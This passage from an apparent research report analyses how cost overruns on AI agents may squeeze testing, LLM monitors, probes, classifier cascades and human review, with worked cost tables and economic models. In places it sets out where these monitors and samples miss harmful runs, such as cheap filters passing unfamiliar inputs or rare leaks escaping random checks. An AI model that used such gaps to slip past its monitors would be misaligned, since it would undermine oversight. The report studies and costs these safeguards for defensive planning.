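There are good reasons to expect smaller overruns in the token bill. A half-finished integration is useless, so a firm that has spent its budget has a strong reason to keep paying. A token bill, by contrast, is the sum of thousands of separate runs, which the firm can cap or stop on any day. The retailer's agent also has a limit on the number of steps per run, which restricts how much any one run can cost. In the experiments on coding agents described earlier, the most expensive of four runs on the same problem cost on average about twice as much as the cheapest, far less than a factor of 280.

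However, that comparison is between repeated runs of one task, and costs vary much more between tasks and between users. An agent that can start subagents without a spending cap also has the kind of dependency that Flyvbjerg and colleagues simulated, since one broken tool can set off retries in hundreds of runs. The surveys of agent budgets can't show whether such extreme overruns are common. The top bracket in IDC's worldwide survey covers every firm more than 50 percent over budget, so it doesn't distinguish a 60 percent overrun from a 6,000 percent one. For now, it seems reasonable to plan for a heavy tail in integration costs and in the costs of uncapped agents, and for a much thinner tail where spending is capped.

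The size of an overrun also affects whether cutting safety work would help. Suppose $50,000 of the retailer's $300,000 project is for testing. If the project finishes on budget, the manager has no overrun to cover. If it runs $40,000 over, cancelling the tests would cover the whole overrun. If it costs $2.6 million, cancelling them would cover only about 2 percent of the overrun, so she has to get more money or abandon the project. Crowding out should therefore be most tempting after a moderate overrun, and the surveys suggest that moderate overruns are the most common kind for agents.

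### Why testing gets squeezed

In a traditional software project, developers agree on the requirements, design the system, write the code and then test it. If the early stages run late and the release date stays fixed, testing gets only the time that is left. Suppose the retailer allows nine months for building and three for testing. If building takes eleven months, a 22 percent delay removes two thirds of the testing time. Similarly, if the total budget is fixed, overspending on building leaves less money for testing, because the firm can't recover what it has already spent.

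Cuts to testing are also the hardest to notice. A missing feature is obvious on the first day, but a skipped test may never matter, or may matter a year later when nobody remembers skipping it. Rushed software needs more testing because hurried developers make more mistakes.

*Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues, 2019) reviews 102 papers on the subject. It counts both tight schedules and a shortage of budgeted hours as time pressure. Most of the higher-quality studies found that pressure raised productivity and lowered quality. Near a release date, developers were more likely to stop working in pairs, a way of checking each other's code. In a survey of 226 people about software reviews, 75 percent named time pressure as an obstacle. In a study of eight projects, overly aggressive delivery dates led teams to skip quality checks in six, and those projects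 failed. But researchers who start from failed projects can't tell how many successful ones skipped the same checks.

The measured effects of time pressure on defects are less consistent than the interview findings. One study of distributed software development found that expected defects rose by 47 percent between the lowest and highest levels of time pressure. Another, at a company with mature development practices, found no significant increase in defects on rushed projects, so good management can apparently prevent some of the defects that time pressure would otherwise cause.

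In one experiment, people who tested software by hand under time pressure each found fewer defects but found more per hour. The researchers calculated that several hurried testers could find 71 percent more defects than unhurried ones for the same total effort, although someone would have to sort out the duplicates. A moderate cut in testing hours may therefore reduce safety less than its size suggests, because the first hours of testing find the easiest defects, but this depends on which defects are dangerous. If the retailer's agent gives wrong opening hours in one conversation out of ten and leaks an address in one out of 10,000, a quick test will find the wrong hours and miss the leak.

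Most of this research is about deadlines rather than unexpected costs, but one study in the review measured budget pressure and schedule pressure separately. Across 66 projects, quality tended to be lower under greater budget pressure (a correlation of −0.51) and higher under greater schedule pressure (+0.51). These correlations don't establish cause, and firms may have given tight schedules to their best teams. Still, this is the closest the review comes to the case of a manager who has run out of money but not time, and it supports the crowding-out hypothesis.

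### When developers hide their shortcuts

A manager can openly decide to test less, but developers can also skip work without telling her, and then neither the budget nor the schedule shows that anything is missing. Robert Austin published a model of the developers' choice in 2001. *Impact of time pressure on software quality* (Basten, Müller and colleagues, 2021) explains the model in detail and tests it.

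Two developers work for the same manager. Each gets a deadline that is unrealistic with probability p, and neither knows whether the other's deadline is realistic. A developer with an unrealistic deadline can do the work properly and report that she is late, or take a hidden shortcut and finish on time. If she reports a delay while her colleague appears to be on time, her career suffers and she loses C. If one of them takes a shortcut, the product gets worse, the company's reputation suffers, and each developer loses Q. If both take shortcuts, each loses somewhat more than Q but less than C.

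Suppose one developer expects her colleague to be honest. The colleague will then be on time only if her own deadline was realistic, which has probability 1 − p. Reporting a delay therefore costs the first developer (1 − p)C on average, while a shortcut costs her Q. She does better by reporting if

p ≥ 1 − Q / C

With C = 4 and Q = 2, the threshold is 0.5. If fewer than half of all deadlines are unrealistic, lateness looks bad, and both developers take a shortcut whenever they can't finish in time. Above that threshold, lateness is so normal that it carries little shame, so both can be honest.

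Austin therefore concludes that when managers add slack (extra time for safety) to a schedule, a little can be worse than none, while a lot works well. Suppose 60 percent of deadlines are unrealistic and both developers report their delays. If the manager adds enough slack to lower the figure to 40 percent, anyone who is late stands out, so the developers start hiding their problems, and 40 percent of tasks contain a shortcut where none did before. If she adds enough to lower the figure to 5 percent, only 5 percent of tasks will contain one.

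But even above the threshold, honesty depends on each developer expecting the other to be honest. If one expects the other to take shortcuts, and so to appear to meet every deadline, she does better by taking shortcuts too. Honesty and shortcut-taking are both stable outcomes, and Austin assumes that the developers will settle on the better one.

Basten and colleagues tested the model on German students who were finishing a software development course. In the first study, 48 students played the game in pairs, for 24 rounds with one partner and 24 with another, and chose between abstract options with known payments. In the second, 124 students did small web-programming tasks for 11 rounds. The researchers set the penalties so that the threshold was 50 percent. The model therefore predicts that students facing an unrealistic deadline will always take a shortcut when p is 40 percent and never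 when p is 50 percent or more.

| Study | Unrealistic deadlines (p) | Shortcuts, as a share of unrealistic deadlines | Shortcuts, as a share of all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | 75% | 30% |
| First | 60% | 42% | 25% |
| First | 75% | 44% | 33% |
| First | 90% | 21% | 19% |
| Second | 40% | 58% | 26% |
| Second | 50% | 45% | 24% |
| Second | 70% | 37% | 27% |
| Second | 90% | 40% | 36% |

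As Austin predicted, students became more honest as unrealistic deadlines became more common. But their behavior did not change sharply at the threshold, and many kept taking shortcuts far above it.

Basten and colleagues conclude that constant time pressure can help quality. The last column makes this hard to accept, because customers care about how many shortcuts are in the product, not what share of the unrealistic deadlines led to one. In the first study, the number of shortcuts fell when p rose from 40 to 90 percent. In the second study, which involved real programming, it rose from 26 percent of tasks to 36 percent, because students were slightly less likely to take a shortcut when a deadline was unrealistic but had twice as many such deadlines.

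The statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks, because the main significance tests treat every decision as independent even though the same students made many decisions and reacted to their partners. When the researchers compared pairs instead, the trend was significant in the later part of the first study but not in the second study (p = 0.173).

Judging by the formula, a manager would do better to make problems less embarrassing to report than to tighten deadlines. If this lowers C from 4 to 2, the threshold drops to zero and nobody has a reason to hide a delay from her, provided they trust each other not to hide delays either. There is some evidence that generous slack can work too. Kuutila and colleagues describe a large software company that added periods with no assigned work to its schedule. Teams with these periods kept to the schedule better and met their release dates.

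Budgets can create the same temptation as deadlines. Suppose each team at the retailer has a monthly token budget for its agent, and some budgets are too small. A team leader who is about to overspend can tell the manager or can quietly stop running the LLM judge that grades live conversations. If few other teams overspend, she has a reason to keep quiet. The model is also less reassuring when a shortcut harms outsiders. Q measures how much a shortcut hurts the developer by damaging the company's reputation. If a leaked address hurts the customer but hardly affects the company, Q might be 0.2 instead of 2, and the share of budgets that must be unrealistic before honesty is the better choice rises to 95 percent. No one has tested this on teams that run agents.

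### Which safety work resembles late testing

Evaluation before release is the closest match to testing in earlier software projects. It comes at the end of the project, often just before a launch date the company has already announced, and the engineers who are late with the integration usually have to do it. The main shortage would be their time. Running the agent on the retailer's 500 test complaints costs only $600 at $1.20 a conversation, but someone has to write new test cases, check the doubtful answers and fix what is wrong.

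An agent also has many releases. Each time the supplier replaces the model, the retailer has to test again, perhaps before the old model is switched off. In one study that Kuutila and colleagues review, testing became more driven by deadlines when a company released new versions more often. A firm that upgrades its agents several times a year may therefore face deadline pressure on testing with each upgrade.

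Like testing, unfinished access limits and guardrails can be dropped when a project runs late. If the retailer is late building the screen on which staff approve large refunds, the manager may be tempted to launch without it. Once the screen works, leaving it out no longer saves time, and someone would have to decide to remove it.

Unlike testing, which comes at the end of a project, monitoring and human review start after launch and continue for as long as the agent runs. The work grows with the number of runs. A manager who cuts monitoring or review can restore it later but can't undo the harm done in the meantime. Because both appear in the monthly budget, managers usually cut them openly, which Austin's model doesn't describe.

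One important exception arises if the manager keeps the retailer's refund reviews at 5,000 a month but halves the staff. The reviewers can report that they can't keep up, or they can approve refunds after a quick glance. In the second case, reported coverage stays at 50 percent, but the share of errors they catch might drop from 80 percent to 40 percent. Expected harm would then rise from $6,000 a month to $8,000, as if she had openly halved coverage, but the change wouldn't appear in any report. She could detect it by slipping a few refunds with known errors into the queue.

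The timing of a cost surprise therefore matters as much as its size. Integration overruns mostly occur before launch, while evaluation is unfinished, so the evidence from software projects applies to them fairly directly. Token bills come after launch, when the first round of testing is over, and put pressure on monitoring, human review and the testing of later versions. Research on software deadlines is much less informative about monitoring and human review than about testing.

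## What monitoring, evaluation and guardrails cost

Before deciding whether to cut monitoring, human review or testing, a manager needs to know how much they cost and which of those costs rise automatically when the agent uses more tokens than planned.

### Fixed costs, costs per run and human time

Some safety costs are fixed, staying the same however often the agent runs. The retailer builds its set of 500 test complaints once and updates it occasionally. *DRBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark for agents that write research reports, itemizes the cost of building such a set. Its 144 cases cost $1,610.61 in model calls, or about $11 each. That figure covers only the cases its developers kept from the 720 they drafted. At that rate the retailer's set would cost about $5,600, plus the wages of whoever checks the answers. Running an agent once on the finished 144 cases cost much less, from $29.80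 to $306.75 across three research agents.

Access limits are also fixed costs. Once an engineer writes a rule that caps refunds at $200, the software applies it to every refund without using any tokens. *MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses ordinary code wherever it can, such as to check which agents may contact each other and in what format. The system calls a language model only for questions of meaning, such as whether the user asked for an action, and skips the call when the agent is only reading data. It reduced the share of attacks that succeeded by 71.5 to 86.3 percent, depending on the agent's model.

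LLM judges, guardrail models and the storage of traces (records of what the agent read, wrote and did) cost money on every run. These costs rise automatically when agents run more often or for longer. A token is roughly four characters of English, so the final 25,000-token transcript of the ten-step run in the earlier example takes up about 100 kilobytes. A month of 100,000 such runs fills 10 gigabytes. But some tracing software saves the full input of every model call, including the history that the agent re-reads, and then the same runs fill 56 gigabytes. If the runs double in length to 20 steps, the transcripts fill 18 gigabytes, or 192 if the software saves every full input.

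Human time includes writing test cases, approving refunds and looking into alarms. It grows mainly with the number of cases that reach a person. It is only loosely tied to tokens, through the length of each case, since a reviewer needs longer for a 40-step transcript than for a ten-step one. Published costs often leave human time out. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), which compares the costs of security agents, counts model calls and paid data lookups but excludes servers, storage and the time analysts spend on review. A firm that bases its budget on such figures will underestimate what safety work costs.

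### The price of an LLM monitor

The cost of an LLM monitor is

(tokens read × price per token read) + (tokens written × price per token written)

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) uses a version of this formula and notes that the first part depends on how often the monitor looks and how much history it reads each time. If a monitor re-reads everything after each step, its token use grows roughly with the square of the run's length, as the agent's does.

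In the 40-step run from the earlier example, the agent starts with 5,000 tokens and adds 2,000 at each step, so the finished transcript has 85,000. We assume the monitor writes 500 tokens for each verdict. *TraceBench* (2026) lists token prices for several models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro at $2 per million tokens read, $0.20 per million read from the cache and $12 per million written. At those prices, reading the transcript once costs 17 cents and writing the verdict costs 0.6 cents, or about 18 cents in total. The table repeats the calculation for two other models and for monitors that check more often. It leaves out the monitor's own instructions and the charge for storing text in the cache.

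| What the monitor reads | Tokens read | Tokens written | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | MiniMax-M2.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole run, once at the end | 85,000 | 500 | $0.44 | $0.18 | $0.03 |
| Each new step, without the history | 85,000 | 20,000 | $1.03 | $0.41 | $0.05 |
| Everything so far, after each step | 1.84 million | 20,000 | $9.80 | $3.92 | $0.58 |
| The same, with caching | 1.84 million | 20,000 | $1.90 | $0.76 | $0.15 |

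The agent's own tokens for this run cost $1.80 at Claude Fable 5.2's prices with caching. One check by Gemini at the end adds 10 percent to that, and a check of the full history after every step adds 42 percent. With GPT-5.5, checking after every step costs more than the run. OODA Loop's *AI agent evaluations the hidden cost of deployment* reports a warning to this effect from Lior Gavish of Monte Carlo, which sells monitoring software and so has an interest in the subject. In at least one published case, grading an agent's work can cost more than the work. PaperBench tests agents on reproducing machine-learning research, and one attempt at a paper costs about $400, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). Grading the attempt costs $66 with a small model as judge and about $830 with a large one.

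Longer runs make monitoring more expensive without anyone deciding to spend more. If the run in the table grows from 40 steps to 80, Gemini's single check at the end costs 34 cents instead of 18, and the uncached check after every step rises from $3.92 to $14.24. Longer verdicts also raise the cost. Pramod and colleagues note that a monitor that reasons step by step before answering writes ten to a hundred times as much. At ten times as much, the 40 verdicts would cost $2.40 to write instead of 24 cents.

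False alarms take up reviewers' time. Pramod and colleagues compare monitors at a setting where up to 10 percent of harmless runs raise an alarm, while in an earlier study they cite, only 2 percent of runs go to people for review. If nearly all of the retailer's 100,000 monthly conversations are harmless, the first rate would produce up to 10,000 alarms a month and the second about 2,000. At $2 a check, reviewing them would cost up to $20,000 or about $4,000. Checking every ten-step conversation once with Gemini would cost $5,600, so a monitor that raises too many false alarms can cost several times as much in wages as in tokens.

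A supplier can monitor its own model much more cheaply with a probe, a very small classifier that reads the numbers the model computes internally, so it doesn't have to process the text again. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), using a comparably capable language model to monitor every interaction could double the cost of the service. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) compares a probe with general-purpose language models on 6,282 agent conversations, with a median length of about 19,000 tokens and a maximum of 221,000. The probe detected 93.1 percent of the harmful passages, and the language model Kimi K3 detected 72.7 percent.

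With 64 users at once, the probe reduced the model's output by 4.8 percent when it shared the model's four GPUs (specialized chips), and by only 0.6 percent when it had its own GPU. But a fifth GPU is 25 percent more hardware, so sharing looks cheaper. The probe also raised more false alarms than Kimi K3. It flagged 0.56 percent of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, compared with 0.03 percent for Kimi K3, although the probe scored every token while Kimi K3 scored each session as a whole. Across 100,000 harmless runs, that would mean 560 false alarms instead of about 30.

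Probes replace a cost per run with the fixed cost of training them. Alfano and colleagues used about a million passages and labelled each one with several calls to a language model. The retailer can't use probes if it rents its model by the token, because it can't see the model's internal activations.

### What a round of testing costs

Public benchmarks give a fair idea of what it costs to test an agent. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compiles the cost, as of June 2026, of one pass over five benchmarks with three leading models. GAIA tests general assistants, and the other four benchmarks test programming.

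| Benchmark | Tasks | Cheapest model | Most expensive model | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | $715 | $935 | $1.43 to $1.87 |
| SWT-bench | 500 | $460 | $810 | $0.92 to $1.62 |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 517 | $641 | $2,270 | $1.24 to $4.39 |
| GAIA | 165 | $122 | $1,305 | $0.74 to $7.91 |
| Commit0 | 54 | $64 | $674 | $1.19 to $12.48 |

Larger comparisons cost about the same per task. The 21,730 runs for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public ranking of agents, cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports a total cost of about $46,000 after the leaderboard had grown to 242 evaluations, or $190 per evaluation.

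One pass isn't enough to show that an agent is reliable, because the agent may succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next. Hugging Face cites a customer-service benchmark on which performance can fall from 60 percent in a single run to 25 percent when the agent has to succeed eight times in a row. Running the leaderboard eight times would raise its cost from $40,000 to about $320,000. For the retailer, eight passes over its 500 complaints, at $600 a pass, would cost $4,800, or 4 percent of its monthly agent bill. Testing costs much more for teams that are still building an agent, since Shi and colleagues say a development cycle can involve dozens of passes.

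Researchers have found several ways to make testing cheaper, but most of them aim to measure how often an agent succeeds rather than how often it does harm. Shi and colleagues stop a run as soon as its outcome is predictable, which saves 13 to 26 percent of the steps and changes an agent's measured success rate by only one or two percentage points on average. In one of their examples, the agent fixed a bug at step 23 and carried on to step 45, so stopping at step 23 would have given the same result. But a safety test has to include those later steps. If the retailer's agent settles a complaint at step 10 and sends the customer's details to the wrong address at step 15, a test that stops at step 10 records a success and misses the disclosure.

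Successive halving can make choosing between agents very cheap. A firm tries all the candidates on a few tasks, drops the weaker half and gives the rest more tasks, repeating this until one is left. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) reports that the method met its target for choosing a good agent on SWE-bench at 6.6 percent of the cost of full testing. But the chosen agent may still have rare faults that none of the tasks reveal.

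A smaller test set has a similar weakness. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) cautions that a partial test can save money but cover the wrong groups of tasks. Suppose only five of the retailer's 500 complaints involve a change of address. A random sample of 50 has a 59 percent chance of missing all five. According to Hugging Face, agent tests can shrink by a factor of only 2 to 3.5 before the ranking of agents becomes unreliable, whereas older question-and-answer tests could shrink by a factor of 100 or more.

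Limiting how many tokens an agent may use during a test also saves money, but *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, shows that such limits change what the agent appears able to do. If the retailer stops its test runs at 20 steps but lets real runs continue to 40, it learns nothing from the tests about how the agent behaves after step 20.

### Checking a sample of runs

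The retailer can also save money by monitoring only a random share of its runs. Call the share s, and suppose k runs go wrong in a month. The retailer overlooks each of them with probability 1 − s and overlooks all of them with probability (1 − s)^k. Its chance of seeing at least one is therefore

1 − (1 − s)^k

| Share checked | 1 bad run | 5 bad runs | 20 bad runs | 100 bad runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
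| 1% | 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 10% | 10% | 41% | 88% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 97% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

On average, the first bad run the retailer sees is the tenth bad run to occur if it checks 10 percent of runs, and the hundredth if it checks 1 percent. These averages are the same however rare the fault is.

In the earlier example, the agent gives the wrong opening hours in one conversation out of ten and leaks an address in one out of 10,000. A reviewer who checks a 1 percent sample of conversations will catch about one fault in 100. If each wrong answer about opening hours costs the retailer $1 in lost business, then with 100,000 conversations a month the reviewer would find the problem on the first day, after about $100 in losses. If each leak does $5,000 of harm, the same sample would take about ten months to find one, and the harm would by then have reached $500,000. A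 10 percent sample would find a leak after about one month and $50,000 of harm. Sampling works well for frequent, minor faults because it finds them before they do much harm, but it fails for rare, severe ones. If a single leak is unacceptable, only a check that runs before the agent sends its message will help.

The formula holds only if the check catches every bad run it examines. If it catches only 80 percent, a 10 percent sample works like an 8 percent sample, and the chance of seeing one of five bad runs drops from 41 to 34 percent. Catch rates are hard to measure when bad runs are rare. *InferenceBench* (2026) used an LLM judge to look for cheating in 180 agent runs, and the judge flagged 11. A human audit of 50 runs found no false alarms and one missed violation. If the audited runs were typical, the judge had correctly flagged only about three of them, so one miss would mean a catch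 rate of about three in four.

Testing before release has the same limits. A classifier raised no alarms in the 3,217 harmless sessions mentioned earlier, but Alfano and colleagues calculated that its true alarm rate could be as high as 0.12 percent. By the same method, an agent that passes all 500 of the retailer's tests could still fail in up to 0.76 percent of conversations, or 760 a month.

The retailer can do much better by choosing which conversations to check. Suppose the agent opens a customer's address record in 5,000 of the 100,000 conversations. Checking all of those and 1 percent of the rest takes 5,950 checks. A random sample of that size would have only about a 6 percent chance of including any given leak, while the targeted sample includes every leak that involves an address record.

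### Cheap checks first

In a cascade, a cheap check examines every run and passes the suspicious ones on to a more expensive check. Compared with running the expensive check on everything, the cost is

(cost of the cheap check ÷ cost of the expensive check) + share passed on

If the cheap check costs a third as much as the expensive one and sends 10 percent of runs on to it, the total is 33 + 10 = 43 percent of the cost of using the expensive check on every run. If new kinds of complaints make the cheap check send on 40 percent of runs, the total rises to 73 percent.

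*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) reports results for a cascade with almost exactly these proportions. The classifiers, built at Anthropic, block requests for help with chemical, biological and similar weapons. The table compares four versions by how much compute they use, how many serious failures hired testers found, and how often they refused real users' requests.

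| Version | Relative computing cost | Serious failures per million test queries | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks of request and answer | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One check of the whole exchange | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe as the first stage | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The two-stage cascade cost 5.4 times less than the single check of the whole exchange, but the updated expensive classifier and more efficient software alone cut the cost by a factor of three, so the cascade accounts for a factor of about 1.8. (The formula would predict 2.3, but the published proportions are approximate.) The cheaper versions still appear to protect the model, although the last three failure rates rest on only two, five and one failures, too few to show which version is safest. The version with a probe sent about 5.5 percent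 of traffic to the second stage. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts that version's computing cost at about 1 percent of the cost of running the model, down from 23 percent for the first classifiers of this kind.

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind also found that a probe that passed uncertain cases to a language model made fewer errors than the language model alone, at about one fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error were wide. But several of their probes did badly on inputs much longer than those in their training data. One missed 10 percent of harmful short requests and 88 percent of harmful long ones. A better design missed 3 percent of the long ones. Training on long inputs also helped, but cost 22 times as much.

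Unfamiliar inputs are the main danger for a cascade. In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested simple classifiers that run on an ordinary processor and judge a text largely by which words and word fragments it contains. On inputs like those in its training data, the best classifier scored 0.968 on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. A fine-tuned language model scored 0.974 but cost $13.54 per million requests, compared with $2.77 for the classifier.

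The best simple classifier caught only about a quarter of harmful requests from sources absent from the training data. A cascade did not correct most of these mistakes, because the first check rated 72 percent of the harmful requests harmless with high confidence and never passed them to the more expensive check. Lowering the threshold for passing cases on helps only with those near it. Larger models were not always better. On text with garbled spelling, the simple classifier scored 0.948 and the fine-tuned language model scored 0.687.

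A cascade is better than a random sample only if the cheap check passes enough of the bad runs on to the expensive check. For 43 percent of the full cost, the retailer could run the expensive check on a random 43 percent of conversations. If that check catches 80 percent of the bad runs it is given, the random sample catches 35 percent of all bad runs. A cascade at the same price catches 72 percent if the cheap check passes on nine bad runs in ten. If the cheap check passes on only 28 percent, as with the unfamiliar requests, the cascade catches 22 percent and the random sample is better. The retailer can find out which case applies by also running the expensive check on a random 2 percent of the runs that the cheap check clears.

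### Which savings keep the protection

Suppose the retailer's conversations cost twice the forecast because they take 20 steps instead of 10. The table shows its estimated monthly safety bill in both cases, with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge and human checks at $2 each. The input filter is a small fine-tuned model like the one Majhi and colleagues priced. They assume a server that is always busy in their price per request, and renting that server around the clock would cost about $730 a month.

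| Safety work | Ten-step runs | 20-step runs |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judge on all 100,000 conversations | $5,600 | $9,600 |
| Staff checks of the 2% that the judge flags | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Staff checks of half of the 10,000 refunds | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Two passes over the 500 test complaints | $600 | $1,200 |
| Server for an input filter | $730 | $730 |
| Total | $20,930 | $25,530 |

The safety bill rises by 22 percent, although the retailer does no more checking than before. Even if the manager cancelled all safety spending, the savings would cover less than half of the $60,000 overrun. More than half of the bill is wages, so the reviewers are the most obvious target for cuts, while cutting the input filter and the tests would save little.

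Some ways of saving money don't reduce protection. A monitor that reads the history from a cache does the same work for less money, and a rule in code can replace a model call when the question has a definite answer. A cascade, which runs a cheap check first, preserves protection only if the firm has tested that check on unfamiliar cases. Random sampling, a smaller test set and a higher alarm threshold, by contrast, save money by checking less. The higher threshold is the hardest of these to notice, because reported coverage stays at 100 percent.

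A cheaper judge also keeps coverage at 100 percent but may catch less. Pramod and colleagues tested monitors of different sizes and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For one kind of misuse, even a very small model scored at least 0.90. For another, their best monitor scored 0.98 with a 27-billion-parameter model but only 0.81 with a 2-billion-parameter one. Judging each run once at the end, instead of after every step, is safe for mistakes the retailer can reverse, such as a wrong credit to an account, but it can't stop a message the agent has already sent.

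Reducing monitoring costs without losing protection usually takes engineering work first. If an engineer who costs $15,000 a month needs two weeks to build and test a cascade, the retailer spends $7,500 to cut the judge's bill from $9,600 to about $4,200 a month, and recovers the money in about six weeks. Checking only a random 43 percent of conversations saves the same amount from the first day and needs no engineer. A manager who has to close a budget gap this month will find the second option easier, even though it leaves more than half of the conversations unchecked.

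## A model of safety spending after a cost surprise

A manager who has to cover an overrun will compare what each check costs with what it saves the firm. Economists have studied nearly the same choice in mining, where the price of metal affects both how much a mine digs and how much it spends on safety. With a few changes, their model also shows when a cost surprise should lead to crowding out and when to careful deployment.

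### Safety in a mine

Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, describe a mine that chooses its output and its safety equipment to maximize

p × q − κ × A(q, T(q), E) − R × E

The first term is revenue, the metal price p times output q. A is the number of accidents, and κ is what each one costs the mine in compensation, insurance premiums, higher wages and bad publicity. E is the amount of safety equipment, and R is the rent per unit. R includes the cost of credit, which falls when the metal price rises because the mine becomes a safer borrower.

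Each additional unit of output (q) adds more accidents than the last, because the mine has to dig in more dangerous places. Training (T) and equipment both reduce accidents. Training takes time away from digging, so T shrinks as q grows, whereas equipment costs only money.

The mine expands until the last tonne earns no more than the cost of the accidents it causes. If an accident costs $50,000 and metal sells for $100 a tonne, the mine expands until the last 1,000 tonnes, worth $100,000, cause two more accidents, including any that result from lost training. It rents equipment until the last machine, at $10,000, prevents a fifth of an accident. The model leaves out wages and fuel, so p is best read as the margin on a tonne.

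When the price changes, accidents change in three ways:

dA/dp = (A_q × dq/dp) + (A_T × dT/dq × dq/dp) + (A_E × dE/dp)

A_q is the number of accidents that one more unit of output adds, and A_T and A_E are the changes in accidents from one more unit of training and equipment. After a price rise, the first term is positive because the mine digs more. The second is also positive because the output lost to training is now worth more, so workers spend less time on it. The third is negative because the mine can afford more equipment. At $150 a tonne, the mine in the example expands until the last 1,000 tonnes cause three more accidents. If better credit lowers the rent on a machine to $8,000, the mine also rents machines that prevent only 0.16 of an accident each. Total accidents could therefore rise or fall.

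Extra cash without a price change has a clearer effect. The value of digging stays the same, so output doesn't change, but the mine buys more equipment and has fewer accidents. This assumes that output, training and equipment affect accidents independently. If better equipment makes extra digging less dangerous, the mine may dig more, and accidents could rise. In US metal mines, injuries rose with the price of a mine's own metal and fell when only its sister mines' prices rose, so the effects of price and of extra cash both seem to be real. Improving safety can also reduce productivity substantially. After a mining disaster, other coal mines in the same state had fewer accidents but were 11 percent less productive in the second year, according to Gowrisankaran, He and colleagues, in *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining*.

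### From metal to agents

The rest of this section adapts Charles and colleagues' model to software, which they did not write about. The table shows what each term becomes.

| Term | In a mine | For an agent |
|---|---|---|
| p | Price of a tonne | Value of a task minus the cost of running it |
| q | Tonnes dug | Number of runs |
| T | Training, which takes time from digging | Testing and staff approval, which hold up runs |
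| E | Safety equipment | Monitors, LLM judges and stored records |
| κ | Cost of an accident to the mine | The part of the harm that the firm pays for |
| R | Rent, including credit | Price of the monitor, including the cost of raising cash |

A higher cost per run affects an AI firm the way a fall in the price of metal affects a mine. The firm earns less on each task, so it runs fewer of them, which reduces harm. It also loses less profit for each hour that testing delays the agent, so the opportunity cost of safety falls. But the firm has less cash to spend on safety. Unlike in a mine, safety measures may also become more expensive. If the monitor runs on the same models as the agent, whatever raised the agent's cost may raise the monitor's too.

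A one-time integration overrun has only the cash effect, because the next task still earns as much as before and an hour of testing therefore delays as much profit as before. The model thus supports the earlier argument that integration overruns are more likely than inference overruns to displace safety work.

The adaptation's weakest assumption is that the last runs are the most dangerous. This would be true of a firm that gave its agent the safest tasks first and withdrew them in reverse order. But a firm that caps tokens cuts the longest runs, which may be harmless.

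### A worked example

Suppose a travel company uses an agent to change bookings. Demand is 100,000 tasks a month, each worth $3 to the company. The company expects to pay $1 to run each task and $0.20 for a monitor that checks it, so it sets a monthly budget of $120,000. The expected harm is $0.50 a task without the monitor and $0.15 with it. Running each task then turns out to cost $2.

If the budget is fixed at $120,000, the company can handle about 54,500 tasks with the monitor, at $2.20 per task, or 60,000 without it. If the budget is flexible, the company can still handle all 100,000 tasks at a profit.

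| Situation | Tasks | Bill | Profit before harm | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The plan | 100,000 | $120,000 | $180,000 | $15,000 |
| Fixed budget, monitor kept | 54,500 | $120,000 | $43,600 | $8,200 |
| Fixed budget, monitor dropped | 60,000 | $120,000 | $60,000 | $30,000 |
| Flexible budget, monitor kept | 100,000 | $220,000 | $80,000 | $15,000 |
| Flexible budget, monitor dropped | 100,000 | $200,000 | $100,000 | $50,000 |

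Under the fixed budget, the same surprise cuts expected harm by almost half if the company keeps the monitor and doubles it if the company drops the monitor. Compared with keeping the monitor, dropping it lets the company complete about 5,500 more tasks but adds $21,800 of expected harm. This is about $4 of harm per extra task, which is more than the task is worth. The company will still drop the monitor if other people bear enough of the harm.

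### The loss share

The loss share is the fraction of the harm that the company pays for. Under a flexible budget, the monitor costs 20 cents a task and prevents 35 cents of harm, so it saves the company money if the loss share is above 0.20 ÷ 0.35, or about 57 percent.

Under a fixed budget, the monitor costs the company more than its price, because every dollar spent on it leaves less money for runs. Dropping the monitor raises profit by about $16,400 and harm by about $21,800, so keeping it pays only if the loss share is above 16,400 ÷ 21,800, or about 75 percent.

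Companies with a loss share between 57 and 75 percent would therefore monitor under a flexible budget and stop monitoring under a fixed one. No other company in the example drops monitoring because of the surprise, since those above 75 percent keep the monitor either way and those below 57 percent would never have bought it. Compared with a flexible budget, a fixed budget reduces harm from $15,000 to $8,200 at companies above 75 percent and from $50,000 to $30,000 at those below 57 percent, but doubles it from $15,000 to $30,000 at companies between the two thresholds.

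Fixed budgets are common. Uber, for example, caps the tokens each employee can use per month. Cohen (2026) argues against such caps in *Our AI agent experience* because a company can recover in the next quarter from overspending but can't recover from being left behind. The travel company would make more money with a flexible budget. With a loss share of 65 percent, its best monthly profit after paying for harm is about $70,000 with a flexible budget and $40,500 with a fixed one. But this assumes the manager knows each task is worth $3. If she can't tell useful runs from wasteful ones, a cap may be the only control she has.

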